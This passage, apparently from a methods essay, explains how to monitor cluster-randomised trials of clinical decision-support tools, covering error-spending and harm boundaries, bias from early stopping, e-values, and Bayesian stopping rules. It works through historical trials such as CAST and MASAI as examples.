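The information fraction also depends on the planned total, which can change. PANDA describes a trial of sabizabulin in patients hospitalised with Covid-19. The sponsor cut the planned size from 300 to 210 after 198 patients had enrolled, so the interim look at 150 patients came at 71% of the information instead of 50%, and the p-value threshold for stopping rose from 0.003 to 0.016. (The formula above reproduces both thresholds.) The trial stopped for benefit, but the US Food and Drug Administration raised concerns about its small size, the high mortality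 on placebo and other matters. In a cluster trial, a new estimate of the ICC could move the threshold in the same way even if the number of patients stayed the same. This is another reason to fix the planned information in the protocol.

If the trial then ends with less information than planned, say 54% because the ICC was 0.02, the investigators can still spend all the remaining error at the last analysis, provided they ended the trial for reasons unrelated to the results. This avoids an unnecessarily strict final threshold, although the trial still has less power than planned.

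Because the number and dates of the looks need not be fixed in advance, a committee could abuse the spending-function method by meeting more often when the results come close to the boundary. DeMets and Lan report that, with the usual spending functions, the type I error changes very little even if the committee more than doubles the frequency of looks in response to a strong trend. Someone determined to exploit a less suitable function could double the error. If the results cross a boundary and the committee decides to continue, the error falls, and the analyst can recover the error allotted to earlier looks and use it later.

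### What has to hold for clusters

These thresholds hold only if the correlation between the z statistics at two looks equals the square root of the ratio of their information, earlier to later. This pattern follows from a property called independent increments, which means that what the new data add to the suitably scaled result is unrelated to what the earlier data showed.

At first sight, a trial whose clinicians all start together violates this. The patients who arrive between the first and second looks have the same clinicians as the earlier ones, so their outcomes are correlated with the earlier outcomes. But the clinician's average after m₂ patients already contains her first m₁ patients, and the two averages have

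covariance = σ² × [ICC + (1 − ICC) / m₂]

which is exactly the variance of the later average. The correlation between the two is therefore the required square root, and the theory carries over. This works for yes-or-no outcomes as well, because the calculation uses only variances and covariances.

The result holds for the simple comparison of clinicians' averages as long as every clinician is present from the start and keeps the same weight. If clinicians join at different times, weighting them all equally makes the correlation between looks lower than the theory assumes, and false findings become somewhat more common. An efficient estimator, which weights clinicians by how much information each provides, restores the assumed correlation because each later estimate already makes full use of the data, so an earlier one cannot improve it. In practice the weights depend on an estimated ICC,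 so the correlation matches the theory only approximately.

Li and Jung (2022) proved that the log-rank test, the usual comparison of times to an event such as readmission, lacks independent increments when patients are clustered. Error spending still works, but the analyst has to simulate the correct joint distribution or derive it, as Li and Jung do.

Watson and Martin (2026), in *Two-stage Adaptive Design Cluster Randomised Trials*, build the independence into the test. They calculate one statistic from the first stage and a second from what the later outcomes add once the analyst has allowed for the earlier outcomes in the same clusters. The combined test is

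Z = w₁ × Z₁ + w₂ × Z₂

where the squared weights are the planned shares of information and add up to one. Because the weights stay fixed, the investigators can add clusters or patients after seeing the interim result without disturbing the distribution of Z.

Watson and Martin applied a stopping boundary to the E-MOTIVE data, which cover 210,132 patients. Their interim look included 64 of the 80 facilities and 79,964 patients. The z-statistic was −5.22, far beyond their cut-off of −2.38, so the trial would have stopped with less than 40% of its patients. Researchers would then have been unable to learn whether the benefit lasted.

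But their stopping rule seems slightly too lenient. It stops the trial when w₁ × Z₁ exceeds 1.96 and otherwise compares the final Z with 1.96. Some trials that stop early would have fallen back below 1.96 by the end, and their false positives add to the usual 5%. With the weights implied by a cut-off of 2.38, I calculate a total false-positive rate of about 5.6%, before any reduction from stopping for futility. The spending function above would put the cut-off at 2.48. The difference doesn't matter for a z of −5.22, which is well past both cut-offs.

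The remaining condition is that the trial has enough clusters. Kahan, Forbes and colleagues (2016), in *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials*, classed 64 of 99 trials as at risk of too many false positives. In 50 of these, the investigators analysed individual patients from fewer than 40 clusters without a small-sample correction, and in the other 14 they reported no adjustment for clustering. Interim looks add to this risk.

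A correction is easy to combine with any of the boundaries. Watson and Martin convert the t statistic into the z with the same tail probability and compare that with the threshold. At the second look of the example trial, with 98 degrees of freedom, t has to reach about 3.32 for z to reach 3.23. Some evidence suggests that moderate numbers of clusters are manageable. *Additional File 2*, the results tables of a 2025 simulation study of fixed and adaptive cluster trials, reports false positive rates of 4.1% with no interim look, 4.5% with one and 3.0% with two. The simulated trials had 15 clusters per arm, 10 people per cluster and an ICC of 0.05.

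Zou's 2002 dissertation, *Interim analyses for cluster randomization trials with binary outcomes*, took up the subject of interim looks in cluster trials with yes-or-no outcomes, and Zou, Donner and Klar introduced group sequential designs for these trials in 2005. When there are few events, the normal and t distributions can both be poor approximations. At a 2% risk, after 10 patients per clinician, about 41 of the 50 clinicians in an arm will have had no bad outcomes. A safer analysis would repeatedly reassign the clinicians to the two arms at random and count how often the difference is at least as large as the one observed.

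### Why an early stop exaggerates the benefit

A boundary limits how often a useless tool looks effective, but it does not make the estimated effect accurate when the trial stops. Suppose the control arm of the example trial has 30 bad outcomes at the second look. The result crosses the threshold of 3.23 only if the tool arm has at most 8. The estimated reduction in bad outcomes would then be at least 73%, even if the true reduction is 50%. The estimate tends to be too high because a trial is more likely to stop when chance makes the tool look better than it is.

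*Sequential methods and trial protocols* shows the size of this bias in a simulation with ten looks and Pocock's boundary. The true effect was 0.35 standard deviations. Trials that found a significant benefit estimated the effect at 0.53 on average, and the other trials estimated it at 0.23.

To look for the same pattern in real trials, Bassler, Briel and colleagues compared 91 trials stopped early for benefit with 424 completed trials of the same questions (*Stopping randomized trials early for benefit and estimation of treatment effects*, 2010). On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the completed ones, so a relative risk of 0.80 in completed trials would correspond to about 0.57 in stopped trials. The gap was largest when the stopped trial had fewer than 500 events. The comparison probably overstates the bias somewhat, because some trials run to the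 end partly because chance made the treatment look worse, like the 0.23 in the simulation. But the example trial is expected to have only 135 bad outcomes in total if the tool works, well under 500, so its investigators should take the bias seriously.

The exaggeration shrinks as the trial collects more information before it stops. At the third look, an observed reduction in bad outcomes of about 45% is enough to cross the boundary, which is less than the hoped-for 50%. If the tool really halves the risk, trials that stop at this look overstate the reduction by about a fifth on average.

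CONCERN is an early warning system that uses machine learning on nurses' documentation to predict which hospital patients will deteriorate. NEJM Journal Watch reports that a recent trial randomising 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, found in-hospital mortality of 0.55% with the system and 0.95% without it. AMIA, the American Medical Informatics Association, gives the reduction in the risk of death as 35.6%. The raw percentages suggest 42%, so the published figure presumably includes an adjustment. This is a large effect for a warning system. But the reporting checklist for Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2025), *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, gives "N/A" for interim analyses and stopping guidelines, so a rule for stopping early on the results can't have inflated the estimate. The estimate may still be too high because of chance or differences between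 the units.

Most of the information would already have been collected by an interim look. If, for example, the ICC was 0.005 and all units started together, half of the admissions would have provided 84% of the information. The spending function would then have set the threshold at 2.19, rather than the 2.96 it would have set if information were measured by patient counts. Stopping there would have exaggerated the benefit only a little, because the second half of the trial would have added little information.

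Trials that stop early can report corrected estimates. DeMets and Lan describe a way to calculate a corrected confidence interval. The method ranks all the ways the trial could have ended, including at earlier looks, and the interval contains the effects under which the actual ending would not have been too extreme. PANDA describes a pancreatic cancer trial that stopped at its first look and reported such an interval. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* notes that investigators rarely use these corrections.

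### Looking at any time

Group sequential boundaries suit a committee that meets four times. But a clinic network that runs a tool in its record software could update the comparison every night, and someone would probably look at the results. Statisticians have developed methods that remain valid however often people look at the data and whatever their reason for stopping.

An e-value is a measure of evidence that can't be negative and whose average is at most 1 if the tool has no effect. It is like the money held by a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against "no effect" at fair odds. If the tool has no effect, the chance that the gambler ever has 40 or more is at most 1 in 40, by Ville's inequality (1939). A trial that stops for benefit when its e-value reaches 40 therefore has at most a 2.5% chance of falsely finding a benefit, even with a look after every patient.

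The simplest e-value is a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data are under a hoped-for effect and under no effect. With θ for the z expected at the end if the tool works as hoped, the e-value at information fraction t is

e = exp(θ × √t × z − θ² × t / 2)

In the example trial, θ is 3.19 for a halving of the risk. The e-value reaches 40 when z passes 3.54 at the first look, 2.81 at the second, 2.72 at the third and 2.75 at the end. These thresholds make it easier to stop early than the O'Brien–Fleming-type rule does, but the final one is much higher than that rule's 2.01.

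The higher threshold reduces power. If the tool halves the risk, error spending with four looks gives the example trial about 88% power. The e-value gives about 79% with continuous monitoring, but only about 71% if the committee looks four times, because the threshold still corrects for looks the committee doesn't take. Restoring 88% power under continuous monitoring requires about 31% more information, which means 131 clinicians instead of 100, or 140 patients per clinician instead of 90. The loss of power is greater if the tool reduces the risk by less than half, but the protection against false findings remains.

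A confidence sequence is the interval counterpart of an e-value. It is a series of intervals, one for each moment of the trial, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true effect. The repeated confidence intervals that DeMets and Lan describe give a similar guarantee for a trial's scheduled looks, by replacing 1.96 with the boundary at each look. In the example trial's final analysis, a common type of confidence sequence, tuned to be narrowest at the planned end, would extend 3.03 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The standard error is 0.36 points, so the interval would be plus or minus 1.1 points instead of 0.7.

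Clustering complicates both methods. If clinicians join in batches and each batch finishes before the next begins, the analyst can calculate an e-value for each batch and multiply them, because the batches are independent. If all clinicians start together, multiplying weekly e-values would count the same clinician's habits as new evidence every week. The analyst instead has to calculate the likelihood ratio for the whole data set at each look, using a model that allows clinicians to differ. The guarantee is only approximate if the ICC and the risk without the tool have to be estimated. It is weakest in the first weeks, when the estimates are poor and people are most tempted to monitor continuously.

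For a trial that enrols for 11 weeks and has a committee that meets a few times, error spending is the better choice for stopping early for benefit. It already allows an extra meeting, and it loses less statistical power than anytime-valid methods, which make more sense for automatic monitoring that continues for months or years.

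## What a harm boundary is, and what it costs

A harm boundary sets how strong the evidence that the tool makes outcomes worse must be before the trial should stop or pause. It mainly protects the patients in the trial, whereas a benefit boundary protects future patients from a useless tool that looked good by chance. Investigators usually state the harm boundary as a z-value for each interim analysis. If z is positive when the tool arm has more bad outcomes, a boundary of 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided p-value of 0.05, and a boundary of 3.29 to 0.0005.

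The harm and benefit boundaries don't have to match. A lower harm boundary lets a trial detect harm sooner, but it also causes more false alarms, in which a harmless tool crosses the boundary by chance. Where to set the harm boundary is partly an ethical question, but before the trial starts, a statistician can calculate how quickly each option would detect harm and how often it would raise a false alarm.

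### Harm, futility, non-inferiority and single cases

Committees use several other rules that look similar to a harm boundary. *Futility approaches to interim monitoring* (DeMets, 2006) traces the futility rule to the Greenberg Report of 1967, which recommended ending trials that could no longer reach their goal. A non-inferiority margin is the largest worsening that investigators would accept in return for some other advantage, such as less work. A trial shows non-inferiority if the whole confidence interval lies on the safe side of that margin. In case-by-case review, clinicians read the records of individual bad outcomes and judge whether the tool contributed.

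In *Issues in data monitoring and interim analysis of trials*, Grant, Altman and colleagues (2005) treat these questions separately. They note that safety concerns outside the main outcome may be too rare or too diffuse for a formal stopping rule. According to PANDA, trials that stop over a safety concern typically have no formal rule for doing so.

Suppose that at the second look of the example trial, with 1,500 patients per arm, 38 patients in the tool arm and 30 in the control arm have had a bad outcome. The z towards harm is 0.91, which is below even a lax boundary of 1.645. For futility, the committee needs the chance that the trial will still show a benefit. If t is the information fraction, θ the z towards benefit expected at the end if the tool works as hoped, and 2.01 the final threshold for benefit,

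chance of showing benefit ≈ 1 − Φ( [2.01 + √t × z − θ × (1 − t)] / √(1 − t) )

With t = 0.43 and θ = 3.19, this comes to about 15%. So even if the tool halves the risk for every remaining patient, the trial will probably fail to show it, and a futility rule set at 20% would end the trial.

If the investigators had instead set a non-inferiority margin of one percentage point, the trial would not have met it, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference (−0.6 to +1.7 points) includes a worsening of more than one point. A review of the 38 records might find nothing that connects them to the tool. The results therefore meet only the futility rule.

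A single case can also justify stopping when no boundary is close. *Statistical Monitoring of Clinical Trials* (Proschan, Lan and Wittes, 2006) describes a diabetes-prevention trial in which one case of liver failure contributed to ending the troglitazone arm. Doctors already knew that the drug could cause liver failure in people with diabetes, and the trial's participants were reasonably healthy. In a trial of a decision-support tool, the equivalent might be a death after a clinician followed the tool's advice to prescribe a drug that the patient's record listed as an allergy. Although one death would barely change z, the committee would have good reason to hide the warnings that day.

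### Two boundaries with separate error budgets

The simplest harm boundary is a mirror image of the benefit boundary. Proschan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a planned sepsis drug trial of 2,000 patients, with a first look after 400. An O'Brien–Fleming-type boundary requires a z of 4.88 at that look. If 20% of control patients had died, the trial would not cross the mirrored boundary until 42.6% of treated patients had died. A Pocock-type boundary that allows 5% false alarms would be crossed at 29.4%. Proschan and colleagues doubt that many committees would tolerate a doubling of mortality. They had sometimes advised against any formal safety boundary, but now recommend having one.

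DeMets and Ware (1982), in *Asymmetric Group Sequential Boundaries for Monitoring Clinical-Trials*, designed asymmetric boundaries for essentially one-sided comparisons, such as a new treatment against placebo. They kept their 1980 method's rule for stopping early when a treatment appears ineffective or harmful, and added O'Brien and Fleming's stricter requirement for stopping for benefit. Their lower boundary therefore covers both futility and harm.

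A later heart-failure trial of metoprolol, MERIT-HF, used asymmetric boundaries because doctors suspected that this type of drug might harm patients with heart failure. According to DeMets, Pocock and Julian (1999), stopping for benefit required a z-score of 3.5 at every interim look, while the harm boundary started at 2.6 and fell to 2.3. At the first look, the one-sided p-value threshold for harm was about twenty times as large as the threshold for benefit. The trial crossed the benefit boundary halfway through.

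Error spending makes the asymmetry easy to set up. The investigators give each direction its own budget and its own spending function, and the analyst calculates each boundary as if the other did not exist. Proschan and colleagues suggest a function for harm that lies between the Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming shapes:

error spent on false alarms by t = 0.05 × t^1.5

In the example trial, the harm boundary allows a cumulative false-alarm probability of 1.4% by the second look. The threshold at that look is 2.26 for harm and 3.23 for benefit.

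A harm boundary that is easy to cross does not raise the chance of a false finding of benefit. A trial stopped for harm cannot later find a benefit, so the boundary can only lower that chance. It lowers it very little, because a tool with no effect rarely looks clearly harmful early and clearly beneficial later. With the example trial's design, a harm boundary of 1.645 at every look would prevent a false finding of benefit in fewer than one trial in 10,000.

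Because a harm boundary reduces the chance of falsely declaring a benefit, the analyst could in principle lower the benefit boundary a little. Proschan and colleagues advise against doing this with a futility boundary, where the reduction is larger. If the benefit boundary had been lowered and the committee continued the trial after its results crossed the futility boundary, the chance of falsely declaring a benefit would exceed 2.5%. The same reasoning applies to a harm boundary, because a committee should be free to continue after a crossing that turns out to be a data error.

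### What each boundary detects in the example trial

Suppose the tool raises the risk of a bad outcome from 2% to 3%. At the second look, the design effect is 1.16 and the standard error of the difference is

√( 1.16 × [0.03 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0.98] / 1,500 ) = 0.61 percentage points

The true difference is one point, so the expected z is 1 / 0.61, or about 1.63, and z varies around this value with a standard deviation of 1. At this look, the committee would therefore detect the harm 49% of the time with a boundary of 1.645, and 4.8% of the time with the strict boundary of 3.29.

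The next table covers all four looks. The false-alarm column is for a tool with no effect, and the other columns are for a tool that raises the rate of bad outcomes from 2% to 3%. The last column gives the average number of extra bad outcomes in the tool arm before the trial stops. This average would be 45 if the trial always ran to the end. It excludes patients who enrol while the committee waits for results.

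| Harm boundary (z) | False alarms | Harm detected by second look | By third look | By the end | Extra bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.645 at every look | 12.5% | 54% | 75% | 85% | 23 |
| 2.73, 2.26, 1.97, 1.82 (error spending, 5%) | 5.0% | 27% | 59% | 77% | 32 |
| 3.29 at interim looks, 1.96 at the end | 2.6% | 5% | 14% | 70% | 42 |

If the control arm has 30 bad outcomes at the second look, the tool arm must have 46 to cross the lax boundary, 52 to cross the middle one and 64 to cross the strict one. The strict boundary has a 70% chance of detecting the harm, but nearly always at the final analysis, when every patient has been treated. On average, it prevents only about three bad outcomes among patients in the trial, compared with 13 for the middle boundary and 22 for the lax one.

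The lax boundary reduces the trial's power to show a benefit only slightly. If the tool halves the risk, about 0.2% of trials cross the boundary by chance. If it lowers the risk by a quarter, just under 2% do, and most of those would not have shown a benefit anyway.

The main drawback of a harm boundary is that it can stop trials of tools that leave outcomes unchanged. One in eight such tools would cross the lax boundary, even though they might save clinicians time. DeMets and colleagues warn that a mistaken early stop can permanently damage a promising treatment's reputation. In the example trial, two-fifths of the false alarms come at the first look, where 19 bad outcomes against 10 are enough to cross the boundary. A committee can reduce the damage by responding to an early crossing by hiding the warnings and checking the data, then ending the trial only if the evidence holds up.

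Clustering also affects the harm boundary. If the analyst measures progress by the share of patients instead of the information fraction, the middle boundary at the second look rises from 2.26 to 2.39, and the chance of detecting the harm by that look falls from 27% to 23%.

A trial with few clusters needs t thresholds here too, but using normal thresholds affects a lax boundary less than a strict one. With ten clinicians, a normal threshold of 1.645 produces a false alarm at a single look in about 7% of trials instead of 5%.

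### The negative trend

The results of most harmful treatments drift gradually towards the harm boundary. After a while, a benefit looks very unlikely, but harm is still unproven. DeMets and colleagues call this "the agonising negative trend". The committee then has to decide whether to stop because the treatment doesn't help or to continue until the trial shows whether it does harm.

Suppose the example trial has 45 bad outcomes in the tool arm and 30 in the control arm at the second look, which is what a rise from 2% to 3% would produce on average. Even if the tool halves the risk from then on, the chance of eventually showing a benefit is about 5%. If the committee continues the trial, the chance of a significant result towards harm at the end is about 76% if the tool really is that harmful, and about 12% if it is harmless. Continuing would therefore give a fairly informative answer, but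 if the tool is that harmful, about 30 of the remaining patients would have a bad outcome because of it.

DeMets and colleagues think the case for continuing a trial to establish harm depends largely on how the treatment is used outside the trial. If doctors rarely use it, the trial can stop once it has ruled out a worthwhile benefit, because nobody will then adopt the treatment. In CONSENSUS II, a trial of enalapril given soon after a heart attack, 11.0% of treated patients and 10.2% of control patients had died by six months. The difference could easily have been due to chance. The committee recommended stopping because a benefit was no longer plausible and doctors did not routinely give the drug this way.

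If a treatment is already popular or has other advantages, stopping at "no benefit" leaves doctors free to keep using it. Milrinone improved heart function and exercise capacity, and patients might have accepted some extra risk for these gains. Its trial, PROMISE, therefore continued until mortality crossed the harm boundary, with 168 deaths on the drug and 127 on placebo. Vesnarinone had stronger evidence in its favour, because an earlier trial had found 13 deaths on the 60 mg dose against 33 on placebo. The committee of the larger VEST trial let it continue well after a benefit had become extremely unlikely. By the end, 292 patients had died on the 60 mg dose and 242 on placebo, in groups of almost equal size.

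Evidence from other trials can justify stopping a trial before it crosses its harm boundary. The CARET trial of beta-carotene in smokers and asbestos workers had not met its stopping criteria when its committee recommended ending treatment 21 months early. A Finnish trial had already reported a similar increase in lung cancer, and together the results were convincing.

By these criteria, a trial of a prototype that isn't used anywhere else should stop once a worthwhile benefit is no longer realistic. A tool already sold to hundreds of clinics is more like milrinone, especially if clinicians value the time it saves. The committee then has a case for continuing until the harm is clear, although this puts patients in the trial at risk for the sake of patients elsewhere. The committee could reduce that risk by asking the investigators to hide the types of warning that seem most likely to cause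 harm, but the trial would then be testing a different tool.

### The arrhythmia trial as a test

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began enrolling in 1987, is a well-known example of a trial that found a widely accepted treatment was killing patients. People with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and three drugs were known to suppress the irregular beats. Doctors were already prescribing two of them, encainide and flecainide, because they believed this would save lives.

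*The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, by DeMets and Friedman, describes a trial that the investigators had designed as one-sided, to test only for benefit. The monitoring board added a harm boundary before any results came in. It made this boundary symmetric with the one for benefit but called it advisory, because the board wanted to be free to stop the trial earlier or later.

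In September 1988, the board saw 19 sudden deaths in one group and 3 in the other. It did not know which group had received the drugs, and it decided to wait because so few deaths had occurred. By April 1989, there had been 33 sudden deaths on encainide and flecainide and 9 on placebo. Deaths from any cause numbered 56 on the drugs and 22 on placebo. The trial had crossed the harm boundary with about 15% of the expected events. The board recommended dropping both drugs, and the investigators and drug regulators learned of this within days.

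Whether 33 deaths against 9 crossed the boundary depended on the boundary's shape. When two groups are of similar size, the difference in deaths divided by the square root of the total deaths gives a rough z, which here is 3.7. The board expected about 300 sudden deaths in all, so these 42 were 14% of the information. At that point, an O'Brien–Fleming-type boundary would have required a z of about 5.9. The trial's own boundary must therefore have been much easier to cross early. A z of 3.7 would also have crossed all three boundaries in the table.

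The September figures gave a z of 3.4, which DeMets and Friedman say would have crossed the advisory boundary. But when staff later searched the clinics for unreported deaths, they found that the true counts at that date had been 22 and 10. These lower z to about 2.1, which would have crossed only the lax boundary of 1.645. The drugs were in fact lethal, so stopping on that evidence would have been right, and it would have ended the trial seven months before the board acted.

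An equally strong early trend towards harm can also reverse. ISIS-1, a trial of atenolol after a heart attack, had an early trend towards more deaths on the drug, with a z of about 2. Its committee let the trial continue, and among the full 16,000 patients mortality was 15% lower with atenolol. A committee using the lax boundary would have been right to stop CAST, but it would also have stopped ISIS-1 and missed the benefit of atenolol. At a z of 2, a committee needs more information before deciding, and a short pause gives it time to collect some.

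The first data to collect are missing outcomes, especially when clinicians know who has the treatment. Proschan and colleagues describe an unblinded heart-failure trial in which the treated group appeared to have more deaths. The board suspected that investigators were following treated patients more closely, so it asked for the status of every participant on a single date, without giving a reason. The new reports showed more deaths in the control group. Clinicians with a decision-support tool might likewise record complications more thoroughly, so a search for missing outcomes has to cover both arms equally.

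CAST continued with the third drug, moricizine, this time with an asymmetric boundary. The investigators also added a placebo group to the two-week run-in, when patients first tried the drug. By April 1991, there had been 12 sudden deaths on moricizine and 3 on placebo in the run-in. This difference did not cross the harm boundary, so the board let the trial continue. Three months later, the count was 15 to 3, which was significant after adjustment for repeated looks, and the main trial had less than a 10% chance of showing a benefit, so the board stopped the trial.

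The effect in CAST was unusually large, with about two and a half times as many deaths on the drugs as on placebo. If a decision-support tool raised the risk from 2% to 5%, the expected z at the second look of the example trial would be 4.2, and the trial would detect the harm about 80% of the time even with a boundary of 3.29. The choice of boundary matters most for moderate harms, which are probably more likely when clinicians can ignore the advice.

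### An absolute floor: the MASAI trial

A harm rule doesn't have to compare the two arms. In the Swedish MASAI trial, software scored mammograms for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the lower-risk images and two read the highest-risk ones. In the control arm, two radiologists read every image without AI. Researchers randomised women individually, so there was no design effect from cluster randomisation.

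The main worry was that a single reader would miss cancers. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues set the lowest acceptable result at more than 3 cancers detected per 1,000 women in the AI arm, and the trial could be halted at a rate of 3. The existing programme found about 5 per 1,000, and they calculated that 80,000 women would give more than 80% power to distinguish that rate from the worst case of 3. The one planned safety analysis, at that size, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, and the trial continued.

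A floor is easy to explain, and the committee can apply it without arguing about the control arm. But it can miss serious harm. If the AI arm had found 3.7 cancers per 1,000, its 95% confidence interval would have been entirely above the floor, even though the arm would have found 27% fewer cancers than the control arm, with a z of about 2.9 towards harm. The AI arm's detection rate can also fall below the floor when the AI has done no harm, if the women who attend have fewer cancers than expected.

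The safety analysis also came late, after four-fifths of the planned 100,000 women had enrolled. By then, in the investigators' worst case, radiologists in the AI arm would have missed about 80 cancers that standard reading would have found. Comparing the two arms after 20,000 women, with a boundary of 1.645, would have had about a 72% chance of detecting a shortfall at that rate, when about 20 cancers had been missed. Lång and colleagues did have some earlier protection, because they checked throughout the trial that the overall share of women recalled for further tests had not dropped below its earlier level. A drop could have meant that readers were missing cancers.

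For its final result, the trial used a non-inferiority margin of 1.20, meaning the investigators would accept up to 20% more interval cancers with AI than without. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so its upper limit is just below the margin. The trial therefore ruled out an increase of more than 18%, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

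## Bayesian stopping rules for clustered data

A committee usually wants to know the probability that the tool is harming patients. Bayesian statistics can provide that probability, unlike a z-value. The analyst starts with a prior distribution, which describes what people know or believe about the effect before the trial, and updates it with the data to get a posterior distribution. A simple harm rule is to stop or pause the trial if the posterior probability that the tool raises the risk exceeds 95%.

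### From a probability to a boundary

Let d be the observed difference in risk, positive if the tool arm does worse, and s its standard error. If the prior is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation ν, then

weight on the data, w = ν² / (ν² + s²)

posterior mean = w × d + (1 − w) × μ

posterior standard deviation = s × √w

probability of harm = Φ(posterior mean / posterior standard deviation)

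Clustering enters through s, which includes the design effect.

A flat prior treats all effects as equally plausible, which amounts to making ν very large. The weight on the data is then 1, and the probability of harm is Φ(d / s), or Φ(z). A 95% threshold corresponds to a z of 1.645, a 97.5% threshold to 1.96 and a 99% threshold to 2.33. The lax harm boundary in the example trial, 1.645 at every look, therefore equals a 95% rule with a flat prior. It causes false alarms in 12.5% of trials of a harmless tool.

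This match depends on having enough bad outcomes for the normal approximation to work. It also depends on which quantity the prior is flat over. Giving each arm's risk a uniform prior between 0% and 100% instead is roughly equivalent to adding one bad and one good outcome to each arm. That hardly matters with 90 bad outcomes per arm, but it does with 10.

### What the prior does to the boundary

With any other normal prior, the z needed to cross a threshold changes from look to look. Zhou and Ji (2021), in *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs*, give a formula for stopping for benefit, which applies equally to harm:

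z needed = q × √(1 + s² / ν²) − μ × s / ν²

where q is 1.645 for a 95% threshold. The table applies it to the example trial. The sceptical prior is centred on no effect and allows only a 5% chance that the tool does as much good as the investigators hope. The enthusiastic prior is centred on the hoped-for fall of one percentage point, with a 5% chance of harm. The worried prior is centred on a rise of half a point. All three have a standard deviation of 0.61 points. The last column gives the probability of harm if, at the second look, 45 patients in the tool arm and 30 in the control arm have had a bad outcome.

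| Prior | z needed at the four looks | Probability of harm with 45 against 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1.645 at every look | 94.8% |
| Sceptical | 2.96, 2.22, 1.99, 1.91 | 87.4% |
| Enthusiastic | 5.41, 3.71, 3.12, 2.89 | 49.0% |
| Worried | 1.73, 1.47, 1.43, 1.42 | 95.8% |

The sceptical prior is equivalent to about 35% of the trial's planned information. It works as if every clinician had already treated about 24 patients and the two arms had done equally well. This makes early stopping harder, and the resulting boundary is close to the error-spending boundary for harm from the last section (2.73, 2.26, 1.97 and 1.82). The Bayesian boundary causes false alarms in 4% to 5% of trials.

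The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) describes sceptical priors as expressing doubt about very large effects. Such doubt is cautious when the committee is considering stopping for benefit, but when it is considering stopping for harm, the same doubt means that more patients are injured before it acts. A trial team that uses one sceptical prior for both decisions has therefore chosen to accept more harm before stopping, perhaps without noticing.

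With the enthusiastic prior, the example trial would detect a rise in risk from 2% to 3% only about 30% of the time, which is too rarely for a rule meant to protect the trial's own patients. One could argue for using this prior because enthusiasts are the people who will keep using the tool, so the evidence of harm should be strong enough to persuade even them. The committee could still look at the enthusiast's probability when judging whether clinics elsewhere would accept the result.

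Clinicians can ignore a decision-support tool, so an effect of almost exactly zero is more plausible than it would be for a drug. None of the priors in the table allows for this. If the investigators put half of the prior probability on exactly no effect and spread the other half like the sceptical prior, the probability of harm with 45 bad outcomes against 30 falls from 87% to 51%. The probability that the tool does nothing is 42%, and the probability that it helps is 7%. A threshold of 95% would be very strict with this prior, so a protocol has to specify the prior and the threshold together.

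The rule can also ignore trivial harms. With a flat prior, the same data give a 79% probability that the tool causes more than five extra bad outcomes per 1,000 patients. A committee that cares only about harms above that size could apply its stopping threshold to this probability instead.

### Asking how the trial would end

A predictive rule uses the probability that the trial would reach a given result if it continued to its planned end. The analyst imagines many ways the remaining patients could turn out, drawing the true effect each time from the posterior, and counts how often the final analysis crosses its threshold. With a flat prior and an information fraction of t, there is a shortcut:

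chance that the final z exceeds c = Φ( (z − c × √t) / √(1 − t) )

With 45 bad outcomes against 30 at the second look, z towards harm is 1.63 and t is 0.43. The predictive probability of a final z above 1.96 towards harm is about 68%. In the last section, the chance of this result was 76% assuming the tool raises the risk to 3%, and 12% assuming it is harmless. The predictive probability averages over these and all other possible effects, giving more weight to those that fit the data better.

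The difference is larger for benefit. Assuming the tool halves the risk for all remaining patients, the chance of eventually showing a benefit was about 5%. The results so far make that assumption very implausible, so the predictive probability is below one in 10,000 with a flat prior, and only about one in 1,000 even with the enthusiastic prior. The predictive probability is therefore a good futility rule, since it doesn't rely on an optimistic assumption that the data make implausible.

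The predictive probability of a statistically significant final result is less suitable for deciding whether to stop for harm. If the tool is probably injuring patients now, whether the final result would be significant is secondary. The predictive probability is more useful for judging what the committee would learn by continuing the trial despite a negative trend.

A predictive rule is also not automatically cautious at early looks. Zhou and Ji note that the predictive and posterior probabilities become equal if an unlimited amount of data is still to come. At the start of a trial, a 90% predictive threshold is therefore only a little stricter than a 90% posterior one. In the example trial, stopping when the chance of a significant final result towards harm exceeds 90% requires a z of 1.96 at the first look, 2.25 at the second and 2.34 at the third. The rule is easiest to meet when the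 committee has the least information, because the flat prior does not shrink a large early difference towards zero.

### A model with clinicians in it

The formulas so far take the standard error as known. A fuller Bayesian analysis models the clinicians themselves. Suppose clinician j treats m patients, of whom x have a bad outcome, and her own underlying risk is p. A common model for yes-or-no outcomes is

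x ~ Binomial(m, p)

p ~ Beta(π × v, (1 − π) × v), with v = (1 − ICC) / ICC

where "~" means "follows the distribution" and π is the average risk in her arm. Statisticians call this a hierarchical model, because patients vary around their clinician's risk and clinicians vary around the arm's average. The analyst gives π a prior in each arm and usually uses a computer to draw thousands of values from the posterior. The probability of harm is the share of draws in which the tool arm has the higher π.

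In the example trial, v is about 178, so the model gives the arm's average the same weight as data from 178 earlier patients of the same clinician. If the average is 2% and 4 of a clinician's 90 patients have a bad outcome, her observed risk is 4.4%, but the model's estimate is 2.8%. The model pulls each clinician's estimate towards the average, more strongly when the clinician has few patients.

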